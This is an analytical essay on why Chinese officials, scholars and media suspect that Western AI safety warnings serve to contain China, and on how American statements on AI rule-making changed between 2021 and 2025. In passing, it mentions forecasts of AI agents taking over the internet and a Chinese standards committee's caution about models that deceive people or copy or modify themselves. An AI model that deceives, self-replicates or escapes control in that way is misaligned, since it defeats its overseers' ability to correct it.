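# Western Aims to Write Global AI Rules and the Chinese Suspicion of AI Safety

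## What the suspicion claims and how it can be checked

Governments, companies and standards bodies are still working out the rules for building, testing and selling artificial intelligence. The United States and China, which have the two strongest AI industries, both want a large say in them. Western governments and AI companies have warned that the most advanced systems could cause mass harm, and many Chinese officials, scholars and commentators suspect that these warnings serve to hold China back. They can point to American officials who have said publicly that the United States and its allies, and not China, should write the rules.

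In July 2021 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a technology conference in Washington, "We can't let China write the rules around AI." *US and allies must set ‘democratic’ rules for artificial intelligence*, by Fromer and Xu Klein, gives her reasons as democratic values, human rights, privacy and the protection of intellectual property. She does not mention catastrophe in the remarks quoted there. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking leading laboratories to slow down on safety grounds and Washington to tighten chip restrictions on China. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese tabloid, responded the next day. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the tabloid described his true agenda as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological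 barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global AI governance.

A cabinet secretary and a company head made these two American statements, about different things. The Chinese inference is that because Americans said openly that they wanted to write the rules, their current talk about safety must be another way to do so. The inference is easier to draw because the same official spoke on both subjects. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) thanked the British hosts at Bletchley Park for gathering countries to discuss "one of the most important challenges facing us all."

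### Discourse power

The inference draws on *huayuquan* (话语权), a concept with no settled English name. Usually translated as "discourse power", it is the ability to set the terms, agenda and norms that others then use, and Chinese political writers count it as a component of national power. DigiChina's *‘Discourse Power’ or the ‘Right to Speak’* (2022), a glossary entry from Stanford University, traces the difficulty of translating the term to its last character, *quan*, which can mean either a right or a power. The full term leaves both readings open, so "the right to speak" is also a fair translation. Zhang Zhizhou, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued for "power" in a party newspaper in 2017, writing that China already had the right and the channels to express itself but had to build up the power.

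Scholars disagree about where the idea of discourse power comes from. One study that DigiChina cites traces it to the founding of the Communist Party in 1921, another finds the first academic uses in the late 1990s, and Denisov (2020), in *The Concept of “Discursive Power” and the Transformation of Chinese Foreign Policy*, describes Chinese theorists reworking the French philosopher Michel Foucault's writing on discourse. Early uses were modest. Chen, in *Discourse Power*, found a People's Daily commentary from 2000 about the weak position of Asian art beside Western art, and a 2003 news agency report that applied the term to carmakers able to do their own research. The idea became more urgent in 2008, when unrest in Tibet was followed by foreign criticism that a growing number of officials and scholars blamed on China's weak discourse power.

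Xi Jinping, who became party leader in late 2012, made "discourse power" a standard term. In a 2013 speech on propaganda, he said that Western media controlled world opinion and called for stronger Chinese discourse power abroad. Zhang Wenxian's *推进全球治理变革，构建世界新秩序* records that in November 2014 Xi told a party conference on foreign affairs to win more representation and discourse power for China and other developing countries. By May 2021, according to Chen, Xi was asking the Politburo for discourse power that matched China's national strength and international status.

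*Chinese Discourse Power* (Thibaut, 2022), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, reports that Chinese government scholars divide discourse power into a "power to speak", or putting forward a coherent view of world order, and a "power to be heard", or getting others to accept that view until it becomes part of norms, rules and standards. A country with too little discourse power is a "rule taker". In 2015, party documents introduced a separate term for the institutional side, institutional discourse power. *中国の制度性話語権の提起とその展開* (Kamo, 2022) defines it as the power to influence how the organisations that shape international order make and carry out their decisions. A country with this power can arrange matters so that another country has little choice, without pressuring it directly.

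Murphy's *Huayuquan 话语权* gives the commercial example of iron ore. China was the world's main buyer, and its importers were free to complain about the price, but Chinese analysts believed that markets and institutions elsewhere set it to China's disadvantage. Huang He, a political economist at Fudan University, wanted the futures markets that determine the price to be in China. In AI, the committees that write standards and the meetings that draft declarations play the role of those markets. Wang Xiujun, then deputy director of China's internet regulator, told a standards committee in 2016 that "whoever sets standards has discourse power."

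The concept also affects how Chinese readers hear Western statements of principle. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Discursive Power* links it to Mao's view that no idea can be separated from the class interest or political programme of whoever proposes it. On this account, Chinese discussions of Western discourse power treat human rights and "universal values" as tools for legitimising American hegemony. A reader who applies the same view to AI will see safety as another such tool. No earnest speech could count as evidence against that conclusion, because a skilled user of discourse power would give one too. That makes the theory a bad test of motives, though its conclusion could still be right in a given case. People can also sincerely believe in an idea that benefits their country.

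Americans reason about China in much the same way. Wong (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argues that a country can entrench its technological position by setting standards instead of following them, and she interprets Beijing's AI diplomacy in that light. Thibaut likewise describes Chinese strategy and advises democracies on how to counter it.

### The four claims

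The containment reading is the view that Western AI safety and governance efforts serve to hold back China's technology and influence. It combines four claims, and people on both sides often treat evidence for one as if it settled the others.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | The US and its allies want to write the global rules for AI | They accept rules from a body they do not lead |
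| Exclusion | They want to keep China from helping to write those rules | China has a working seat where the rules take shape |
| Denial | They want to slow China's AI development itself | Chips and chipmaking machines reach China on ordinary commercial terms |
| Pretext | Stated concern about catastrophic AI risk is a cover for the aims above | They give up some advantage in order to reduce the risk |

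The Global Times editorial makes all four claims within a few lines. Other Chinese statements are narrower. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, complained to the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in search of technological hegemony. Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, takes this as a reference to American chip controls. On that reading, the complaint is about exclusion and denial, and it could hold even if the fear of AI is sincere. The Foreign Ministry was also milder than the newspaper about Amodei's essay. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson Guo Jiakun warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which only hints at the pretext claim.

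The pretext claim is about motive, so it can be true even if the danger is real. *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), the Chinese text of the Global Times editorial in Beijing Daily, acknowledges that fast progress in AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and calls this a problem for all humanity. It objects to what Amodei wants to do about the problem.

Ambition, exclusion and denial can all be real even if the claim that safety is a pretext is false. Suppose a minister is frightened by evidence that the next generation of models could walk a small group through making a pathogen. She trusts her own country's laboratories and inspectors more than a rival's. So she pushes for her government to write the testing rules, keeps the rival out of the drafting because she expects it to weaken them, and blocks the sale of the chips it would need to train such a model. To the rival,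 her policy looks the same as that of a minister who only wants to win and uses safety as cover. But fear is her reason for all these measures, so she isn't lying about her motive, even if she is wrong or flatters herself about whose laboratories deserve trust.

Her sincerity would not make the policy easier for the rival to accept. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that, from Beijing's perspective, the question is what cooperation on safety would consist of if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

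Safety warnings can also be insincere without being part of an effort to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argues mainly that the American companies are protecting their market position, and points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion in a share offering. If a company exaggerates danger to burden smaller American competitors, its warnings are a pretext for profit, and that would be little evidence either way about whether Washington is using safety to contain China. Anthropic would also gain from limits on Chinese rivals, so its statements on either point need independent support.

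### Standards, export controls and catastrophic risk

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how to build, test or manage a technology. Most standards are voluntary, but a regulator can make one binding in practice. No model can legally launch in China without passing the standards of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator issued a set in March 2025 that, according to the China Media Project, requires developers to assemble a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly, and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Whoever writes the test therefore decides what "safe" means, and a safety standard can include political requirements that have nothing to do with AI escaping control.

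An export control is a government limit on selling listed goods to named countries or companies. In AI, the goods are mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them, because training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes enormous computing power. Amodei's essay asked for these controls and two other kinds of measures: a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and better protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Export controls do not always single out China. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026), a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, cites reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed controls on two Anthropic models, which temporarily restricted access for foreigners in general. Such a measure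 fits a complaint about "America First" policy better than the denial claim.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass harm from advanced AI, either because someone misuses it, for instance in a biological or cyber attack, or because people lose control of it. Chinese scholars study this risk too. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection, examines how terrorists and criminal networks could misuse frontier models. On loss of control, Amodei's essay makes the extreme forecast that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slow down, ABC News reports. The definition excludes privacy, intellectual property and democratic values. Raimondo's 2021 remark is therefore relevant to the ambition claim but hardly to the pretext claim, since she gave no warning of catastrophe that could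 have served as a cover.

Key terms are ambiguous in both Chinese and English. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and Huang notes that the official English version of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative uses "security" where earlier statements had "safety". Some Western writers define catastrophic risk broadly. The China Media Project cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who includes AI that helps authoritarian regimes manipulate information and public opinion. Under that definition, a Chinese lead in AI is nearly a catastrophe in itself and slowing China counts as a safety measure, so nobody can tell the pretext claim from the denial claim. Limiting "catastrophic risk" to misuse and loss of control keeps the two claims distinct.

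### What each kind of evidence can show

Speeches and strategies show declared aims. When an American official says publicly that the United States and its allies should write AI's rules, that is good evidence of ambition, at least for that official and that administration. It is poor evidence of private belief, because a public statement commits a speaker to little and speakers adapt to their audience. Raimondo, for example, was addressing a conference run by a commission that existed mainly to deal with the risks lawmakers saw in China's technological advances. Statements that rank one aim against another are better evidence. Liang and Hu quote the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as calling the prospect of China pulling ahead in AI the "biggest risk", above safety and job losses. That ranking suggests which concern would give way in a conflict.

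Membership lists show which countries are excluded, but not why. The G7 left China out decades before its members discussed AI, so a G7 text on AI excludes China because of the group's existing membership. If governments set up a new AI body with an entry rule that China cannot meet, that is stronger evidence of intent. Committee records and UN votes also help in judging intent, because they show how governments behave in bodies where China has a seat.

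Trade measures show a government's priorities because they cost somebody money. A government that bans its chipmakers from selling to a large market has put denying chips to that market ahead of revenue, and one that relaxes the ban has partly reversed that choice. Motive is harder to infer, because a government could impose the same ban out of fear of catastrophe or fear of losing a race. Telling these motives apart depends largely on which goods the ban covers and what a buyer could do to get a licence.

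An act is a costly signal of sincerity when an insincere actor would be unwilling to accept its consequences. A state that invites a rival to a safety summit faces domestic criticism and gives up some control over the final text, but it would sacrifice far more by accepting limits on its own laboratories. The Global Times already applies this reasoning to companies. Its reporters argue that a firm that truly believed in slowing down would act like it, and they compare Anthropic's appeal with its computing deals, including $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon Web Services over ten years. The comparison is fair, but a firm that fears the race may also keep spending if it expects its rivals to continue. Heavy spending therefore does not distinguish a liar from someone who feels trapped, and formal tests of sincerity have to deal with this problem. Amodei told CBS News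 that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

Beijing's conduct should be read the same way. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay on the same weekend as Amodei's, listing six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. A week later, The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) described Beijing rejecting the American pacing plan while releasing an updated risk framework. By the standard the Global Times applied to Anthropic, those warnings would look hollow, since China is not slowing down either. But a government can fear a technology and still refuse to slow its development on a competitor's terms, and anyone who allows that explanation for Beijing has to consider it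 for Washington too.

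## Chinese writing on Western AI safety talk: officials, scholars and the public

Chinese officials, state media and scholars often write that Western governments want to set the rules for AI and exclude China from drafting them. Far fewer write that Western fear of catastrophe is a sham, and some of those who do also treat loss of control as a real danger. The Global Times editorial of September 2026, which made all four claims, is among the most hardline of these writings.

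### Officials and state media

The Foreign Ministry complains mostly about exclusion and denial. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against AI partnerships with "authoritarian regimes". Beijing replied that it opposed drawing ideological lines, overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, according to MLex's *China opposes ideological lines, national security overstretch in response to US VP* (2025). Vance had said little about safety that Beijing could dismiss as a pretext. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted at the time that the United States did not sign the summit's call for more regulation. Xi Jinping objected to "overstretching" again at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, as Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

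In March 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids. An American source familiar with its thinking justified the plans on safety grounds, citing "the lack of guardrails" in China. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the spokesperson Mao Ning responds by calling the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. She criticizes American conduct but does not question whether the Pentagon's worry is sincere.

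State media make accusations of bad faith more freely. People's Daily Online published *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026) in June, a month after Trump and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI. It accuses American institutions, companies and politicians of "fabricating false narratives and deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation." But the alleged falsehoods are about China's AI industry, not the dangers of AI.

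Britain's plan for the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, prompted a burst of Chinese commentary, much of which welcomed the meeting but expressed distrust of the hosts. Global Times' *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023) backs the summit "regardless of any subjective calculations" and calls for global rules to act as AI's steering wheel and brakes, while objecting to exclusive groups and technology barriers. The newspaper's attack on Amodei three years later was far harsher, but that piece responded to a call for chip restrictions rather than an invitation to a summit. *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules* (Zhang Zhouxiang, 2023), a China Daily column, argues that China's presence would stop "certain countries" from hijacking the summit to dictate the rules.

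Of the commentary on Bletchley, Liang (2023), *Rules or barriers?*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, comes closest to the pretext claim. Liang writes that an AI rebellion "still seems like a sci-fi plot" and that a more realistic worry is that leading countries and companies will use rules to preserve their lead. But Liang's doubt about the danger is not evidence that British ministers doubted it too.

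### Discourse power in scholars' accounts

Scholars say more openly than diplomats that AI safety is a pretext, and they make the argument in terms of discourse power. In October 2023 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city government, published *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building international rules for AI development") with centres at Tsinghua and Peking University. In it, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) argue that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands are trying to monopolise the making of AI rules. They describe coordination against AI risk as the "banner" under which Britain called its summit. In their view, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak let slip the real intention when he spoke of consolidating joint British and American leadership in future technologies. They add that Britain wanted an international AI regulator in London to control discourse power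 over the rules.

Sunak's remark supports the ambition claim, but the report gives reason to doubt that the risk was only a pretext. It calls value alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human goals and values, a major safety challenge. It recommends tests for dangerous capabilities and quotes without mockery the 2023 statement by researchers and executives that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It then advises China to seek the leading role in building international rules. The report evidently treats fearing AI and wanting to lead its governance as compatible when China does both.

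*人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su, 2023) is a Tsinghua paper mainly about military AI. Zhu and Su write that developed countries use "soft rules", or non-binding principles, to build up their own advantage. They think the Pentagon promotes its "responsible AI" policies partly to win discourse power. They concede that American forces have more experience with the technology and so would naturally write policies sooner, but they object that American officials ignore this when they accuse China of secrecy.

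Other scholars see motives that have little to do with China. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, just before the Bletchley summit that Sunak wanted to make Britain's presence felt after Brexit and to distract from problems at home. In the same article, Zhao Chen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that Britain was competing for discourse power, and that fears of AI being misused or getting out of control made guardrails urgent.

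Some of this literature is about how Americans portray China. A 2024 discourse analysis, *基于费尔克拉夫三维框架的美国人工智能决策联盟涉华话语分析*, applies the linguist Norman Fairclough's method of examining a text's wording, how people produce and use it, and its social setting. It finds that the American AI policy community pairs China with Russia, chooses negative words and assumes that China is a threat. It attributes this partly to a mindset of technological hegemony. Liang and Hu quote a similar portrayal by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who called the United States AI's "superhero" and China its "supervillain".

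When Chinese writers address a domestic audience about chips, their usual theme is that the West is denying China technology. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion piece for the Chinese-language site Huanqiu, Zhang Xin (2025) accuses some Western countries of using technology blockades to contain other countries' development. The piece also lists loss of control over the technology among AI's risks.

| Text | Claims it makes | Western evidence it cites |
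|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Su, March 2023 | Ambition and exclusion; a hint of pretext, about military AI | US technology chief Michael Kratsios on principles for like-minded democracies; French minister Cédric O on common rules as a defence against a Chinese model |
| Lu, Tian and colleagues, October 2023 | Ambition, exclusion and pretext | Sunak on joint leadership; American technology strategy |
| Zhang Zhouxiang, October 2023 | Ambition | British MP Iain Duncan Smith's attack on the invitation to China |
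| Global Times, November 2023 | Exclusion and denial | Former prime minister Liz Truss's letter asking Sunak to withdraw the invitation |
| Liang, November 2023 | Ambition, exclusion and denial; close to pretext | Truss's opposition; American bans on chip sales |
| Foreign Ministry, in MLex, February 2025 | Exclusion and denial | Vance's Paris speech |
| Zhang Xin, 2025 | Denial | "Small yard, high fence" technology controls |

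Britain invited China over the objections of Truss and Duncan Smith, though only for the first day, according to Liang. None of this evidence includes a Western official admitting that warnings of catastrophe are a cover.

Since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, some Chinese scholars have complained that Washington cares too little about safety. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, describe American policy as stripped of ethics, minimal in regulation and increasingly systematic in its sanctions, though they still see room to cooperate on safety. Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力*, cite earlier research that found confrontation rising in American AI strategy while attention to governance faded. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan, who worries that containing China is pushing safety aside.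 These complaints fit badly with the claim that safety is a pretext, because a government that plays down safety can hardly be using it as cover, although an American company might still do so.

A few scholars explain the friction without assuming bad faith. Qi (2025), in *超越二元论*, sorts AI relations between countries by how high a risk is and how easily the parties can identify it. Countries that rate a danger differently will differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take, and this alone can cause disputes over governance. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, take AI's security risks seriously but reject the popular comparison with nuclear weapons, partly because a Cold War frame reduces the world to two players. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, examines the paradox that experts agree on shared risks while countries go on competing.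 Dong suggests that defining AI risk has itself become a contest, in which states and companies promote the accounts that suit them, and advises treating this contest as a way of learning about an uncertain technology. The argument would also apply to Chinese accounts of risk.

### Chinese scientists' own fears

Chinese scientists were writing about catastrophic risks from AI before Western governments held summits on them. In 2021 Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun of Peking University and five colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most tasks. They warned that if a system improved itself until it far surpassed people, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, identifies Gao as the only scientist to have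 led a Politburo study session on AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticizes the paper for proposing evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then calling that route extremely difficult a paragraph later.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, began speaking more urgently about AI safety in 2023. That October he and Xue Lan, a leading government adviser on technology policy, joined Western scientists in a paper warning that unchecked AI could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity." Zhou Bowen, who heads the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues for what he calls the AI-45° Law, which holds that capability and safety should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Logogram credits his laboratory with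 some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

These scientists have their own interests and are not always consistent. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who said in 2022 that people had "already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards. Huang signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models, but later said the right response was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear. The Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has produced little safety research.

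By 2024 the concern had reached party documents. That July the Third Plenum, a meeting of party leaders that sets economic and social policy, called for oversight systems for AI safety. Sheehan takes the clause's placement alongside disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity as a sign that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public. An official explainer made this less clear by mentioning jobs and privacy. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, of September 2025, also mentions loss of control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, count building a safety framework as part of a "Chinese plan" for the world, so a Chinese document on AI risk, like a British one, can also be a bid for influence.

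*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares Chinese and American statements about AI. Wasil and Durgin searched for the Chinese term for AGI, took further keywords such as "existential risk" and "alignment" from the results, and prioritized statements by officials and the academics who advise them. They looked for comparable American statements, including testimony to Congress. They found that experts in both countries described intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. Chinese texts also described politically forbidden content as a security risk. At the time, the US government had an AI safety institute, but the Chinese government did not.

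Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged the danger, so their search could show that such statements existed but not how common they were. They described it as neither systematic nor comprehensive. The official Chinese material is also thin. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety, three come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and two of those are about illegal or politically forbidden content. In the third, the committee tells companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin, Sheehan, and Logogram all use the 2021 Peking University paper as evidence, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

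China now has a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its arrival a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. According to CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying told a Paris audience that China had chosen a network over a single institute so that many bodies could take part. More recently, the heads of two leading Chinese AI developers, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu, have spoken publicly about AGI and stressed safety evaluation, according to Xiao (2026) in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*.

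All this makes it hard to maintain that catastrophic risk is a Western invention.

### Censorship and audience

Chinese experts can't speak with complete freedom, and a prominent one may be repeating a message on instruction. Logogram argues that they can still speak fairly freely on questions the leadership hasn't settled, so what they choose to say is informative. Some may take up AI safety to join a global class of farsighted scientists. The theory that they talk about it to lull foreigners is weaker, because most of the statements Logogram collected were in Chinese, and many came from speeches given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

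Joint statements with foreigners are harder to interpret. When Chinese scientists signed one around the time of the Bletchley summit, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said he would not be surprised if they had cleared it with officials. Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, note that such approval could itself signal official concern. China's attendance at the summit was also ambiguous. Sheehan observes that officials feared others would cut China out of AI governance, so Beijing had reason to sign the declaration whatever it thought of the risk.

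The containment reading also appears in writing for both foreign and Chinese readers. Beijing Review, China Daily and the English Global Times address foreigners, while the Shanghai and Tsinghua reports and the Huanqiu article make similar claims in Chinese. Chinese diplomats at the United Nations are vaguer. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) conclude in *Framing AI at the UN* that the diplomats were deliberately ambiguous in 2024 and 2025, preferring broad principles.

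Some Western observers suspect that Chinese "safety" is a cover for political control, much as Chinese critics suspect that Western safety talk is a pretext. The China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the regulator's standards, which put political security first. This shows that the companies work under both agendas, but it doesn't rule out that their engineers worry about losing control of a model.

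### Readers of Western essays and the wider public

Chinese technology media have been surprisingly warm toward Western safety writing. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, May 2026), Calvin Duff collected 61 mainland sources on four essays. The essays were Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which argues for preserving American dominance through an AI Manhattan Project; "Superintelligence Strategy", on deterrence between states; "AI 2027", a scenario of a race between the United States and China; and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026). Duff estimates that coverage of each of the last two reached more than a million readers.

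He classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on an essay's content, and found the general tone serious and sympathetic. AI Era, a popular WeChat account, described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", though his essay treats the Communist Party as a grave threat.

Many readers would not have learned that from the coverage. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and for Amodei's essay the figure was 18 per cent. One financial news site published a nearly complete translation but left out the paragraph that singled out the party, and a recruitment firm's version changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves, out of caution or because their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

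The warm reception is decent evidence that technically minded Chinese readers take warnings about superintelligence seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the containment reading, because the cuts removed passages on American advantage that might have made readers suspicious. Duff concluded that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. By September, the state press was attacking Amodei's next essay for passages of the kind that the earlier coverage had tended to leave out.

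Duff's sources are mostly technology and finance outlets, and neither his count nor a reading of scholars measures public opinion. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* describes a public that is hopeful about AI and sensitive to foreign domination. According to the article, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" recalled the Opium Wars. A more everyday worry is losing jobs to AI. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that this fear has risen sharply over the past two years among ordinary people and policy specialists, and that the party has begun to worry about the fear itself.

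## Official statements: who should write the rules for AI

Chinese writers who accuse Washington of wanting to write the rules for AI can quote American officials from both parties. Between 2021 and 2026, those officials kept the ambition but changed the reasons they gave for it. In 2021 they spoke mainly of democratic values. By 2023 they were also warning about safety, and since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 they have talked mostly about markets, national security and winning a race. His administration also rejects the very idea of global AI governance, so the kind of rules Washington wants is less clear than it was in 2021.

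### Democratic values in 2021

Raimondo made her remark about China on 13 July 2021 at an event hosted by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had set up the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. According to Fromer and Xu Klein, Raimondo named the new US-EU Trade and Technology Council as a forum for working on AI with allies.

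Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the same audience that the alternative was a future with "absolutely no privacy, no trust, no security." Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, also spoke, and according to NTD, a broadcaster strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, he contrasted American "universal rights and democratic values" with China's failure to separate civilian from military uses of new technology. He concluded that the United States had to protect its innovation and industries from such misuse, an aim closer to denying China technology than to writing rules. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, promised to compete with China without cutting corners on "safety, security, or ethics."

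European officials made similar statements. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice president of the European Commission, warned that AI "may be misused for mass surveillance or social control," as in China. She urged those who believe in the dignity of the individual to "come together to shape the standards of technology." Mircea Geoană, NATO's deputy secretary-general, accused Russia and China of developing AI with little regard for human rights or data privacy.

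The summit is strong evidence of Western ambition to write the rules for AI. It is also good evidence of exclusion, because the speakers used type of government to distinguish the countries that should write the rules from those that should not. Neither account of the summit reports Raimondo or any other speaker warning that AI could escape human control or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

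### Safety and leadership in 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The Washington Times (2023) quotes her promising that the United States would work with allies and partners "to create new rules and norms" for AI. She cited AI-powered cyberattacks and manipulation as reasons. The conservative newspaper described the speech as a declaration that the Biden administration would lead in setting international rules. Harris's own words were softer. She wanted "a common set of understandings among nations" and did not mention China in the remarks quoted.

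She also announced the US AI Safety Institute, which was to develop standards for testing models and share its work with a British counterpart. From the start, its remit also included guidance for regulators on discrimination, privacy and ways of authenticating content. Harris added that 30 countries had signed an American declaration on responsible military AI.

The speech fits the claim that safety is a pretext better than anything at the 2021 summit, because Harris combined a warning about danger with a plan to write rules. Chinese readers could also find reasons for distrust in other statements from the time. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called that week for more public money for AI, warning that otherwise "we'll fall behind China", and Sunak had talked of joint British and American leadership in future technologies. But a government that believed its own warning would also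 want testing standards. American companies were making most of the leading models, so an institute that tested such models would probably have started with theirs.

### Dominance of standards in 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the centre's duties, which include representing American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and working with another government laboratory "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards."

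Lutnick's department went further than Raimondo, who wanted a group of democracies to write the rules. It wanted one country, the United States, to dominate the standards. Its statement is about the most direct official evidence of an ambition to write global AI rules.

The same list of duties still includes a good deal of safety work. CAISI was to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by Chris MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore calls the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, sees a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The list supports MacKenzie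 on the testing of dangerous capabilities and Carvao on priorities. Its examples of risk do not include loss of human control, which worries many safety researchers most.

Lutnick also accused others of using security as a pretext. "For far too long," he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He was accusing his political opponents of trying to control American innovators, and did not suggest that they had used safety to contain China. A Chinese critic who quoted this as an American confession that safety was a cover would be overstating it.

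Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* reports that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same year, after the Paris summit, and treats the change as part of a wider move away from safety.

On 23 July, seven weeks after the CAISI announcement, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with "a race to achieve global dominance" and calls for the United States to spread American systems, hardware and standards worldwide. An export programme would sell them as a package.

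The plan's passage on rule-making is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The full text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. The White House argues that too many of these bodies' efforts on AI have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance."

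Only the third complaint is about China. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, so Chinese influence can hardly be the main objection to what those groups produce. The first two complaints apply at least as well to European governments, which had the most developed AI regulation. The heading makes the passage seem more focused on China than it is.

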